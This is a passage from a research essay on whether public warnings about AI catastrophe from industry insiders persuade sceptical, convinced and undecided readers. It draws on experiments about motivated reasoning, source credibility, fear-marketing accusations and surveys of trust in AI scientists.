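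Unlike most AI warnings, a correction reports something that other people have already checked, such as what inspectors found in Iraq. Coxon's post was a forecast, which a reader can reject without disputing any known fact. The replications are therefore better evidence that people will accept news of the Hugging Face break-in than that they will accept that AI could kill everyone by 2030.

### Opposed groups often move together

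Guess and Coppock's own three experiments resemble the case of a warning more closely, because the researchers mostly asked people for their opinions on disputed policies, not their beliefs about settled facts. They measured each person's opinion first, then randomly assigned what that person would read or watch.

The first experiment took place in June 2016, about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida. A nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans either saw invented research linking strict gun laws to less gun violence, saw invented research linking them to more, or saw no research. Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The clearest was among supporters of gun control. They had the most reason to resent evidence against strict laws, but seeing it cut their support by seven or eight percentage points.

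Opponents of gun control changed their views less than supporters did, but this doesn't necessarily mean they were more stubborn. Among people who saw no evidence, only 19% of opponents favoured stricter laws, compared with 93% of supporters, so opponents' support had less room to fall.

In their second experiment, which had 1,169 participants, Guess and Coppock showed people two videos about the minimum wage, sometimes both arguing for the same side. The third, which had 686, used updated versions of the death penalty studies from 1979. These counts come from *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which lists small corrections that leave the conclusions unchanged.

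| What people saw | What researchers measured | Change among people opposed beforehand | Change among people in favour beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two videos for a higher minimum wage, instead of one on each side | Preferred hourly minimum | +$0.60 | +$1.40 |
| Two videos against, instead of one on each side | Preferred hourly minimum | −$0.70 | −$1.70 |
| Two studies finding that executions deter murder, instead of two finding the reverse | Belief in deterrence, seven-point scale | +1.0 | +1.0 |
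| The same studies | Support for the death penalty, seven-point scale | +0.2 | +0.7 |

In every row, people on both sides moved in the direction of the evidence they had seen. Political scientists call this parallel updating, and Coppock later argued in a book that it is the usual pattern in persuasion. Across all three experiments, 23 of the 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence. Only 11 of the 24 were statistically significant, which weakens the result a little, but random errors would not usually produce such a consistent pattern.

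"Parallel" is also too strong a description of the results in the table. The two sides moved by almost the same amount on whether executions deter murder, but supporters moved about three times as far as opponents on whether to have the death penalty. People can accept a fact without changing the policy they want, perhaps because they want it for other reasons. For example, someone may oppose executions as cruel whether or not they deter anyone.

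A warning can persuade both sceptics and worried people without bringing them closer to agreement. If sceptics raise their estimate of AI risk from 5% to 10% and worried people raise theirs from 60% to 65%, the gap between them stays at 55 percentage points. A journalist who interviewed both groups the next day would find the same disagreement and might conclude that the warning had achieved nothing.

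Guess and Coppock acknowledge that their method has limits. An average can hide a few people who moved against the evidence, and participants had to look at evidence they could have scrolled past in ordinary life. The experiments were also fairly civil. The researchers speculate that where opponents routinely insult each other, people may come to distrust any argument from the other side, and evidence might then drive them apart. They left this for others to test. The argument about AI in autumn 2026, with its talk of doomers and fear marketing, was closer to that hostile setting than to an online survey.

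### When distrust is reasonable

Even if people do react differently to the same news, this may be because they trust different sources, not because of motivated reasoning. Someone who has watched technology companies exaggerate for twenty years has a reason to discount what those companies' employees say, whether or not the conclusion is welcome.

Writing about climate change in 2019, James Druckman and Mary McGrath pointed out that much of the apparent evidence for motivated reasoning would look the same if people were trying to be accurate but disagreed about which evidence was credible. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have made a related criticism of the usual experiments. Democrats and Republicans differ in both what they already believe and what they want to believe, so when they react differently to the same message, researchers can't tell which difference is responsible.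 Nyhan grants that the effect of wanting a particular conclusion is hard to isolate.

Kahan's experiment shows why it is hard to tell what leads people to reject an expert. Suppose a woman has good grounds for thinking that the climate is warming, and she meets a scientist with fine credentials who denies it. She may doubt him because the denial offends her group, or because, from what she knows, people who deny it are usually wrong. Either way, she tells the researcher that the scientist isn't much of an expert.

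A little arithmetic makes the reasonable version precise. The formula is a form of Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for revising a belief:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. A person who puts the chance of serious danger from AI at 20% has prior odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The probability equals the resulting odds divided by one plus those odds.

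In an example with invented numbers, three people each see a 20% chance that the danger is serious before they read the same insider's warning. Anna trusts the insider. She thinks there was a 40% chance that someone in that job would publish such a warning if the danger were serious, and a 10% chance if it were not. Dividing 40% by 10% gives a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises her odds from 0.25 to 1, so she now sees a 50% chance that the danger is serious.

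Ben suspects that the warning is publicity. He thinks there is a 55% chance that the company's staff would talk like this if the danger is serious, and a 50% chance if it isn't. The ratio of the two is 1.1, so he ends up putting the chance of serious danger at about 22%. He has taken the warning into account and given it very little weight, which to anyone watching would look the same as ignoring it.

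Carla sees the warning as manipulation. She thinks a company with a dangerous product would keep its staff quiet, while one with a disappointing product would welcome frightening stories about how powerful the product is. She puts the chance of the warning at 40% if the danger is serious and 50% if it is not. The ratio of these is 0.8, so her estimate that the danger is serious falls to about 17%.

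Carla is a case of belief backfire, but she has made no error in reasoning. She may be wrong about how companies behave, but given what she believes about them, a lower estimate is correct. Guess and Coppock make the general point that Bayes' rule permits backlash if people disagree about how likely the evidence would be under each possibility. The reasons people trust a source are therefore likely to matter a great deal.

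The same formula shows why a change in percentage points can mislead. The table applies each of the three ratios to people with different starting beliefs.

| Belief in serious danger before the warning | After, if they trust the insider (4) | After, if they suspect publicity (1.1) | After, if they see manipulation (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 81% | 76% |
| 20% | 50% | 22% | 17% |
| 2% | 8% | 2% | 2% |

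Everyone in the trust column gives the warning the same weight, but the person who started at 20% gains 30 percentage points, while the person who started at 2% gains fewer than six. A researcher who compared only those gains might wrongly conclude that the sceptic was being stubborn.

People can also go wrong by counting the same piece of news twice. If two insiders reached the same view independently, Anna could multiply by 4 again and arrive at 80%. If the first had merely persuaded the second, the second's agreement would add almost nothing. Colleagues at an AI company read the same internal documents and talk to each other, so ten signatures from one office deserve less weight than ten from people who have never met. The signatures may still show that the view is common in that office.

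In these terms, motivated reasoning means choosing the ratio to suit the conclusion. A motivated reader would call an insider a brave expert or a company mouthpiece depending only on whether he liked what she said about AI's dangers. Taber and Lodge partly agree with both descriptions of their students. They think it can be reasonable to give weight to a carefully formed opinion, especially if the new information comes from political opponents. But someone who interprets every new fact to fit what they already believe can never learn from any of them.

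### An experiment that could separate the two

Showing people two insiders with the same biography and opposite conclusions would not establish whether they reject a warning because they want it to be false. As with Kahan's scientists, participants' earlier beliefs would affect whom they found credible, whether or not they wanted either conclusion to be true. A better experiment would randomly assign which conclusion participants have reason to want.

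Researchers could use a lottery to test whether people discount a warning because of wishful thinking or because they distrust the insider who gave it. Each participant would get a randomly assigned ticket. Half the tickets would pay $50 if an independent panel later judged a new AI model safe, and the other half would pay if the panel judged it dangerous. Participants would say how far they trust the insider, read the same warning about the model, and then estimate the danger. Because the tickets are assigned at random, the two groups should start with similar beliefs and trust. If those who would profit from a safe model discount the warning more, wishful thinking is affecting their judgement. If the tickets make no difference, but people who distrusted the insider beforehand are less persuaded by the warning whichever ticket they hold, distrust is the better explanation.

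The researchers could also randomly tell some participants that the insider's past forecasts had mostly come true and others that they had mostly failed. If sceptics resist because they distrust the insider, a good record should win some of them over, whereas those motivated to reject the warning would look for another objection.

Fifty dollars is a weaker motive than loyalty to a party or a profession, so a null result wouldn't show that people are free of motivated reasoning in general. Researchers could instead pay participants for accurate answers and see whether their disagreements shrink. Nyhan reports that they do shrink in surveys about political facts, but it isn't clear why, because people who are paid may think harder or just guess differently. A survey about human extinction has the further problem that nobody yet knows the correct answers, so researchers can't tell whom to pay.

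### What to expect from readers of an AI warning

These experiments suggest different reactions from convinced, sceptical and undecided readers, although all of what follows is inference from other subjects.

People who are already convinced will probably accept a new warning with little scrutiny, as students in Taber and Lodge's study did with arguments they agreed with, so their praise is a poor guide to the warning's quality. The warning also can't strengthen their belief much, since someone who is already 80% confident can rise only 20 points. If it affects them, it is more likely to make them care about a danger they already accept. In The Argument's poll, most people who thought extinction likely did not treat AI as a leading issue, so many of them could still come to care more.

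Sceptical readers will object most to a warning, especially if they are well informed. An engineer who thinks current AI methods are a dead end can raise ten objections to a resignation post where a casual reader can raise one. Still, the experiments give more reason to expect sceptics to move slightly towards the warning, on average, than to move away from it. Their objections show that they rate the evidence poorly. People in the death penalty experiments also rated unwelcome evidence poorly, but when researchers randomly assigned which evidence they saw, their views still moved towards it.

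Suspicion of fear marketing does not by itself make backfire likely. If the quarter of Americans who told Politico's pollster that such warnings are marketing reason like Ben, a warning barely changes how worried they are. They would become less worried only if they also believed, like Carla, that such warnings are more common when the danger is small, which the poll didn't ask about. A firm sceptic who starts at 2% can fall by at most two percentage points, too small a change for an ordinary survey to detect.

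Undecided readers have the most room to move in either direction. Taber and Lodge found the least bias among students with weak opinions or little political knowledge, though they attributed this to a lack of motivation and counterarguments rather than to greater fairness. In the minimum wage experiment, people with middling views raised their preferred wage by $1.51 after two videos in favour and lowered it by 93 cents after two against. If an insider can sway undecided people, the company's reply presumably can too. Persuasion experiments that use messages about AI are a better guide to how much their views shift.

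A public can also seem to be polarising when undecided people make up their minds. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao found that moving from a moderate position to an extreme one does happen but is infrequent. They distinguish this from starting out neutral and arriving at a moderate view, which they call "articulating a position". After a widely read warning about AI, a pollster might find fewer people answering "don't know" and more on both sides. The country would look more divided even if nobody who already had an opinion had changed it.

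Not everyone in the middle of a scale will react like this. Taber and Lodge measured separately how extreme students' opinions were and how strongly the students held them. The two measures were barely related, with correlations of no more than 0.2. People who hold moderate opinions firmly would probably respond to a warning like anyone else with a settled view.

All these expectations assume that people read the warning, but many who might be moved by it will not. According to Nyhan, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website during the 2016 American election campaign also read the fact-check. Sceptics who never open an insider's post may still hear about it from someone making fun of it, and they then react mostly to the joke.

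## Which insiders are believed, and by whom?

Anna and Ben, the invented readers in the likelihood-ratio example, drew different conclusions from the same warning because she trusted the insider and he suspected the insider wanted publicity. Since at least the 1950s, psychologists have studied why people trust some speakers more than others, though mostly with invented speakers and topics such as river pollution and crime. Two of the studies below are about people who work on AI: a national survey about AI scientists, and a set of focus groups that heard about warnings from AI executives. Neither compared a researcher who resigns with a chief executive or a professor, so any ranking of the three by credibility is an inference.

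### Not seeing the truth and not telling it

Source credibility has two parts, expertise and honesty, and a speaker can have one without the other. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, varied them separately in five experiments on used cars. Participants judged what a car was worth after seeing estimates from people who had examined it. These people differed in mechanical expertise, and each was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or neutral. Estimates from people with more expertise had more influence. A buyer therefore can neither ignore an estimate from a skilled mechanic who is the seller's friend nor take it at face value. Listeners are in much the same position with an AI researcher who owns shares in the company.

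In 1978 the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken published an experiment on two reasons for discounting a speaker. A speaker with a **knowledge bias** has a distorted view of the facts, perhaps because of his background or because he has seen only some of the evidence. A speaker with a **reporting bias** may see the facts clearly but is unwilling to describe them accurately.

*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes a study in which participants read about a town in the American West whose main company had to change how it disposed of waste. A drastic change could put the company in financial trouble, while a gradual one could permanently pollute the local river. The participants, who initially had no strong view, then read a pro-environment campaign speech by a lawyer running for mayor. Information about his background, with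 either environmental or industrial interests, led them to expect a knowledge bias. Information about his audience, either company workers or a crowd of environmentalists and tourism businessmen, led them to expect a reporting bias.

When the lawyer's speech matched his environmental past, participants thought he meant it but found him less persuasive, because they assumed his past had biased him. People can evidently accept that a speaker is honest and still give little weight to what he says. When the speech matched what his audience wanted to hear, participants thought he was insincere and again found him unpersuasive. He was more persuasive when he contradicted his past or his audience.

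Both suspicions come up in arguments about AI. Critics who call the warnings fear marketing allege a reporting bias, since they think insiders are selling something. Critics who say that AI researchers spend their days among people who expect superintelligence, and have talked one another into it, allege a knowledge bias. The computer scientist Cal Newport has made both accusations. In *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, he treats the bleak claims of AI companies as a strategy. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he instead blames their "ideological commitments to superintelligence". The second accusation would stand even if every researcher at Anthropic were honest.

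Chaiken (1980) found that people involved in an issue responded to the arguments and paid little attention to how likeable the speaker was, while uninvolved people relied more on the speaker. Few voters treat AI as a leading issue, so many people who hear a warning about it probably judge the speaker first.

Distrust of a source can also fade. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave people identical material under the names of trustworthy and untrustworthy sources. At first people discounted the material from untrustworthy sources, but over time they tended to separate the content from its source. Someone who dismisses a resignation post as marketing may remember the claim a few months later and forget why they dismissed it.

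### Speaking against one's own interest

Speakers tend to impress audiences when they seem to have every reason to say the opposite. In a well-known study that Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams published in 1966, a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive, according to the summary in Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human. Chapter 8*. A criminal gains nothing from stricter policing, so listeners look for another reason for his opinion, and the most likely one is that the facts support it.

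Wood lists several more experiments in which speakers who defied expectations seemed more honest and expert, and changed more minds, than speakers who confirmed them. But in one 1968 experiment, speakers who said what the audience expected lost a little credibility but were just as persuasive as speakers about whom the audience had no expectations.

A later experiment used a real political dispute. In 2009 opponents of President Obama's health reforms falsely claimed that "death panels" of officials would decide whether sick people deserved care, and about 30% of Americans believed it. Berinsky (2015), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, randomly assigned people to read the rumour alone, the rumour with a correction from medical and retirement associations, or the same correction with a politician's denial added. The politician was a Republican senator for some readers and a Democratic congressman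 for others. Both had helped to draft the provisions behind the rumour, so they had similar expertise, but only the Republican was contradicting his own side.

Cooperman's *How to Handle Rumors* reports that, among the 876 participants who passed two attention tests, 46% of those who saw only the rumour rejected it. That rose to 60% with the associations' correction, stayed at 60% when the Democrat joined in, and reached 69% when the Republican did. The Republican's denial worked best on both Democrats and Republicans, which suggests that people were not simply following their own party.

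The nine-point difference between the two politicians could be due to chance, and the three corrections did about equally well in the full sample of about 1,600 people, which included those who had skimmed the stories. Among people who had read the Republican's denial, the share who rejected the rumour had fallen by about ten points a week later. The denial also did little to increase support for the law. Of those who read it, 48% supported the law, compared with 51% of people who had read nothing.

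An AI executive's warning about AI counts as a statement against interest, like a criminal's call for more policing, only if the audience thinks it hurts the speaker. Someone who believes that fear sells AI will hear the executive praising his own product, and will be put off by a warning that impresses other listeners. Wood also suspected that a surprising speaker has less effect when the message is very far from what the listener already thinks. If so, even the ideal messenger may struggle to persuade people who find the idea of extinction absurd.

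### What each kind of speaker knows, gains and loses

People who warn about AI differ in what they can see and in what they stand to lose by speaking. The table shows the usual position of four kinds of speaker, though individuals vary. No experiment has measured how much the public trusts each kind.

| Speaker | What they know | What they may gain by warning | What they may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
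| Chief executive | Unreleased models, company plans and finances | Investors' interest, a name for responsibility, rules that burden rivals | Nervous customers, freedom from regulation |
| Current employee | Their own projects and much internal discussion | Public standing, influence over the company, perhaps a higher share price | Promotion or the job itself |
| Departed employee who gave up equity | The same, up to the day they left | Fame, work with campaign groups | Shares, salary, future jobs in the industry |
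| Outside academic | Published research and released models | Attention, grants, advisory posts | Industry funding, colleagues' respect if the warning looks foolish |

Insiders who know more about a company tend to be less independent of it, because the people who see most of its work are usually the people it pays. A chief executive is the best informed of the four and has the most trouble proving his honesty. An academic can more easily show that he is not selling anything, but a company can answer that he has never seen its latest models. A departed employee who gave up equity comes closest to having both knowledge and independence, but AI models change within months, so his knowledge soon goes out of date.

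The credibility of current employees is harder to judge. Evan Hubinger, who publicly backed Coxon while still at Anthropic, risked annoying his employer but kept his job. Sympathetic listeners may think he can do more good inside the company, while suspicious ones may think the company didn't mind what he said.

*Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, cites evidence that climate scientists can campaign for a policy without the loss of public credibility that academics sometimes fear, particularly if the policy is widely accepted, such as cutting carbon emissions. Most Americans want more regulation of AI, so a professor who asks for it probably risks little credibility. One who wants all AI development to stop might risk more, since the public is far more divided over a pause.

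### The case that warnings are advertising

Claiming that a product could end civilisation also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which can attract investors who discount the danger. Olson (2026), in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* similarly describes *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on AI's dangers by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a pitch to investors that presents the company as the responsible developer of the most consequential technology in history. Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after the essay came out.

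Warnings about future harms from AI can also draw attention away from present ones. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that companies' unsubstantiated claims of power distract from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. The cigarette makers spread doubt about a harm that was already happening, while Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies fill the debate with talk of harms that might happen later.

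Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, adds that when AI companies ask for regulation, they may want rules that raise costs for their rivals. He also complains that insiders offer round numbers, such as a 10% chance of extinction, without evidence, and that journalists repeat them. Newport objects that Anthropic describes the grim future its products might bring and then goes back to building them, which he wouldn't expect of people who believed their own warnings.

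The argument is most persuasive when it doesn't depend on anyone lying. Suppose some researchers sincerely expect catastrophe and others don't. A company that benefits from talk of catastrophe has no reason to quiet the first group, and may put them in front of journalists. These researchers would all be honest, but the public would hear far more alarm than a fair sample of researchers would express. A listener who understood this would give the warnings less weight without thinking badly of anyone who made them.

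Investors are unlikely to have agreed to put $30 billion into Anthropic because of an essay they had read two weeks earlier, and Anthropic raises money so often that almost anything it publishes will come shortly before a funding round. Still, the investment shows that the essay didn't frighten investors away. Amodei's warning did his company little harm, so it shouldn't get the extra trust that people give to statements against the speaker's own interest.

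Conduct is ambiguous too. A person might believe that someone will build dangerous AI anyway and that it had better be someone careful. This belief is convenient for anyone who runs an AI company, but it is at least consistent with both building AI and warning about it.

Some evidence suggests that sounding cautious is popular. In a survey of American voters, the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* found much more agreement with calls for care, or even with condemnation, than with lavish praise of AI. The most popular optimistic statement came from Sam Altman of OpenAI; 38% agreed with it and 18% disagreed. An executive who wanted approval would therefore have a reason to sound worried whatever he believed, although people who agree with him won't necessarily buy his product.

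### Personal cost, consistency and agreement from outside

Defenders of the warnings point first to insiders such as Kokotajlo, who risked his OpenAI shares, and Coxon, who gave up equity at Anthropic. People trying to raise a company's share price don't normally give up their shares, so this is a good answer to the charge of reporting bias, though not for executives, who keep theirs. Doubters can still suspect some other reward, such as fame, and The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* was sceptical of Coxon's image as a "Good Samaritan".

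Personal sacrifice does much less to answer a charge of knowledge bias. Suppose Ben hears that the insider gave up a fortune, and he stops suspecting that the warning is a bid for publicity. He still thinks that AI researchers alarm one another, so he considers a sincere warning only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is serious as if it isn't. The warning therefore raises his estimate of the chance of serious danger from 20% to 27%, well short of Anna's 50%. To move him further, the insider would have to show good judgement, for example with a record of forecasts that came true.

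Another reply is that insiders have been consistent. Lichtenberg notes that people more senior than Coxon had given some version of the same warning at least four times since 2023, so nobody made it up for Anthropic's 2026 share sale. But the companies were already selling AI in 2023, and a warning from before the speaker had anything to sell would be better evidence of sincerity. Some executives have also changed their message. Altman spoke of existential risk in 2023, but by April 2026, according to Olson, he and his peers had largely moved on to other dangers.

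The marketing theory finds it hardest to explain why people with nothing to sell agree with the insiders. For example, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the 2024 "right to warn" letter. Not all of this support is fully independent. Hinton had worked at Google until the previous year, and academics who rely on the companies' own reports are partly repeating what insiders told them. Some independent experts, such as Gary Marcus, disagree, and a fair listener would count them too.

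The charge of fear marketing concerns a company's motives, but the danger it advertises may still be real. Jones scorns the industry's predictions, yet he regards rogue AI that builds bioweapons or attacks critical infrastructure as a serious risk. Insiders can avoid the argument over motives by offering evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the speaker. Fortune (2026) reports that Coxon's critics asked for such evidence, including the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who wanted "actual proof and receipts".

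### How Americans rate AI scientists

Americans think less of AI scientists than of other scientists, and doubt their honesty more than their ability. Pollsters asked 767 adults about climate scientists in November 2023, 779 about "scientists working on artificial intelligence" in February 2024, and 1,547 about scientists in general across the two surveys. The percentages in the table come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023* (2024).

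| Share who agreed that these scientists... | AI scientists | Climate scientists | Scientists in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| are competent | 49% | 62% | 70% |
| are trustworthy | 28% | 54% | 59% |
| share my values | 15% | 38% | 36% |
| give the public unbiased conclusions about their field | 23% | 47% | 45% |
| create unintended consequences and new problems | 59% | 40% | 37% |

AI scientists trail scientists in general by 21 points on competence and 31 on trustworthiness. Many people had no settled opinion of AI scientists rather than distrusting them, since 45% neither agreed nor disagreed that they are trustworthy and only 27% disagreed.

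In a separate question, respondents rated how much they trusted various groups to act in the best interest of "people like you". For AI scientists, 54% said a little or not at all, compared with 63% for business leaders and 28% for scientists in general. The public therefore seems to see AI scientists more as businesspeople than as scientists, and insiders may gain little trust from the prestige of science.

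Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, combined these and similar questions into a five-point scale and added a survey of 1,716 people from February 2025. AI scientists came last in both 2024 and 2025, and their overall rating didn't change significantly. Comparing people by ideology rather than party, the team found that liberals gave higher ratings than conservatives in every field. The gap was 1.32 points for climate science and 0.85 for science in general, compared with 0.48 for AI in 2024 and only 0.28 in 2025. Ideology explained 31% of the variation in how people rated climate science and 2% for AI.

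In early 2025, the public viewed AI scientists less favorably than climate scientists, but opinion of them was less divided by party. That may have changed, because the survey came before most of the disputes over AI insiders and before Trump's attacks on "doomers". Conservatives and liberals also have different grounds for suspicion. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* reports that conservatives worry about ideological bias in chatbots, while liberals worry about technology executives' closeness to power.

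Low ratings for AI scientists may not make an insider who criticises them less credible. Respondents were probably thinking of people who build AI rather than those who quit in protest. Most already believed that AI research creates unintended problems, and a researcher who resigns in protest says much the same thing. The survey had no questions about dissenters, so it can't show whether the public trusts them more than it trusts their former colleagues.

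### Executives' warnings and the Hugging Face incident

The closest thing to a test of AI insiders as messengers comes from Engagious, a firm that tests political messages. It ran two rounds of dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. Conservative and liberal men and women took part in focus groups, and Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises the results.

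The script in favour of AI safety began with problems people already knew about, such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then covered catastrophic dangers and ended with six policies, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies. In July, the script's reason for taking the catastrophic dangers seriously was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

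OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a week before the first round, and more details emerged over the following weeks. For the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the break-in. It reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect". People no longer dismissed the future dangers as implausible fearmongering, and many were horrified. Most had not already heard of the break-in, so news coverage alone probably doesn't explain why the August groups reacted differently.

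Participants in July supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. In August, conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation, but they distrusted bureaucracy and so preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits America adopted, and most of those men favoured a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them. Engagious also tested an optimistic script that argued against regulation, and participants disbelieved many of its promises about health, food and the economy.

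These findings fit the idea that a checkable event persuades people who don't trust the speaker, but they are far from proving it. Engagious did not randomly assign people to hear about the executives or the break-in. It ran the two versions weeks apart and also changed other parts of the script. In August, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done poorly, with the more successful claim that AI is dehumanising. It also added an admission that the dangers sound like science fiction, which may have made sceptics more receptive. Any of these changes could have contributed to the improvement.

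Focus groups are usually small, and Engagious doesn't give the number of participants, their scores, or who paid for the work. The summary treats the optimistic script as "opposition", so the client may well have wanted a persuasive case for regulation. That possibility is a reason to want the full data, but not to reject the results, since such a client would want to know what really works.

The test compared company heads with an event, not with researchers who had resigned, so even a perfect version would provide little evidence about Coxon or Kokotajlo. Because the script named Musk, Altman and Amodei together, the result can't show whether conservatives objected to one of them, to all three, or to trusting technology executives at all.

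### What an accusation of bias does to a speaker

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on attacks against a speaker's credibility, in which the speaker was a chatbot. The participants were 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief about economics that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT tried to talk each person out of the belief in a three-round conversation.

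Before the conversation, participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. The first saw no message. The second read a general caution that AI systems can be biased. The third read that ChatGPT's training material leaned towards the party they opposed. The fourth read the same message as the third, along with true facts that made Altman look like a supporter of that party, and saw a photograph of him with one of its leaders. In this group, Republicans read that he had donated to Joe Biden's campaign, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

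Among people who saw no message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 among people who read that the chatbot leaned towards the other party, and by 0.86 among those who also read about Altman. The message that mentioned Altman therefore cut persuasion by 28% (uncertainty range 16% to 40%). It also reduced the share of people who abandoned the belief completely from 34% to 22%. The general caution about bias made almost no difference.

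The attack worked on both parties, and the difference between them was too small to distinguish from chance. People who had read the fuller version wrote more and argued back more, much as Taber and Lodge's students did with arguments they disliked, but the chatbot kept nearly three-quarters of its influence. On average, people responded more like Ben than like Carla, the reader whose estimate fell.

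The result probably carries over to human insiders in direction but not in size. A 28% cut would shrink a ten-point rise in people's estimate of AI risk to about seven points, but there is no good reason to expect the same percentage. Participants were discussing settled questions in economics with a machine that could answer their objections, whereas someone reading a resignation post sees a forecast about the end of the decade and gets no answer to theirs. People may also care more about a person's motives than a chatbot's, which would make an accusation more damaging.

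The accusation was also different. Participants heard that the speaker favoured the other party, while critics of AI insiders mostly accuse them of selling something. That charge could do less harm, because it doesn't set one party against the other, or more, because it gives everyone a reason for doubt. The experiment more closely matches cases where critics bring up an insider's political donations. If people treat insiders as they treated ChatGPT, specifically accusing an insider of helping the other party will do more harm than saying generally that everyone in AI has biases.

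## Do warnings of catastrophe change the minds of undecided people?

Several experiments suggest that people who read that AI could destroy humanity rate the danger slightly higher than people who read nothing. None of these experiments identified undecided people beforehand and reported how a warning affected them. The closest evidence comes from a lecture audience at Harvard, where the people who knew least about the subject raised their estimates most. All the research below is about AI except the work on fear appeals, which is mostly about health. Hardly any of the messages came from an AI insider.

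### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested the critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. The experiments ran in the first half of 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants saw five headlines with their opening lines, about either catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would all sound alike.

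In the first experiment, people who saw the catastrophe headlines rated AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe 0.28 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who saw nothing. In the third, the difference was 0.25, equivalent to one reader in four moving up one point and the rest not changing. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, where the difference was 0.31, little more than half as large relative to the length of the scale. That smaller result could easily be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would pass the usual statistical test by chance even if headlines had no effect, so they corrected for the number of tests. Only the two five-point results remained statistically significant after the correction.

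The question was also loosely worded. It asked how likely AI was to cause a problem "or be capable of causing" it, and a person can believe AI could wipe out humanity without expecting it to. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this and later asked separately about likelihood and impact, but the effects they describe for catastrophe come from the question that included capability. Those effects are better evidence of what readers think AI could do than of what they expect it to do.

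The headlines about catastrophe did not consistently distract people from present harms. Participants in every group thought present harms more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher. Critics could fairly reply that they were concerned with newspapers and legislatures rather than individual readers. Front-page space and hearings are limited, even if one person can worry about both dangers at once, and an experiment with headlines can't show whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms there.

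Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples by ideology, but their article gives averages for everyone together, so it doesn't show whether Democrats and Republicans responded differently.

### Longer articles about everyday risks

A full article can have a larger effect than a few headlines, at least when it covers familiar subjects. About 3,000 Americans took part in a May 2024 survey experiment published in *Science Communication*. Before answering, some read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits for jobs, health care, public safety and education. Others read a similar-length article on its risks in the same areas, which warned, for example, that students might stop learning to write. A control group read only a short definition of AI. The table shows how much each article's readers differed from the control group.

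| Opinion, on a seven-point scale | After the benefits article | After the risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have good effects on jobs, health care and daily life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| AI's development should continue | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Federal regulation is important | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No clear change | +0.31 |

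The risks article changed opinions at least twice as much as the benefits article, and only the risks article increased support for regulation. It also made people less likely to believe that science can solve problems without creating new ones. That could be awkward for insiders, who are often scientists.

The true effects may be smaller. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so it lost nobody this way and ended up with 1,330 people, against 829 and 877 in the other two groups. If impatient people think differently about AI from patient ones, the groups may have differed before anyone read an article.

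The risks article was also mostly about everyday harm, so it can't show what effect a warning of extinction would have. An earlier experiment tested a one-sentence warning of extinction, which may be about as much as someone takes in when scrolling past an insider's post. Of people who read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", 55% supported developing it, compared with 58% of people who didn't read the sentence.

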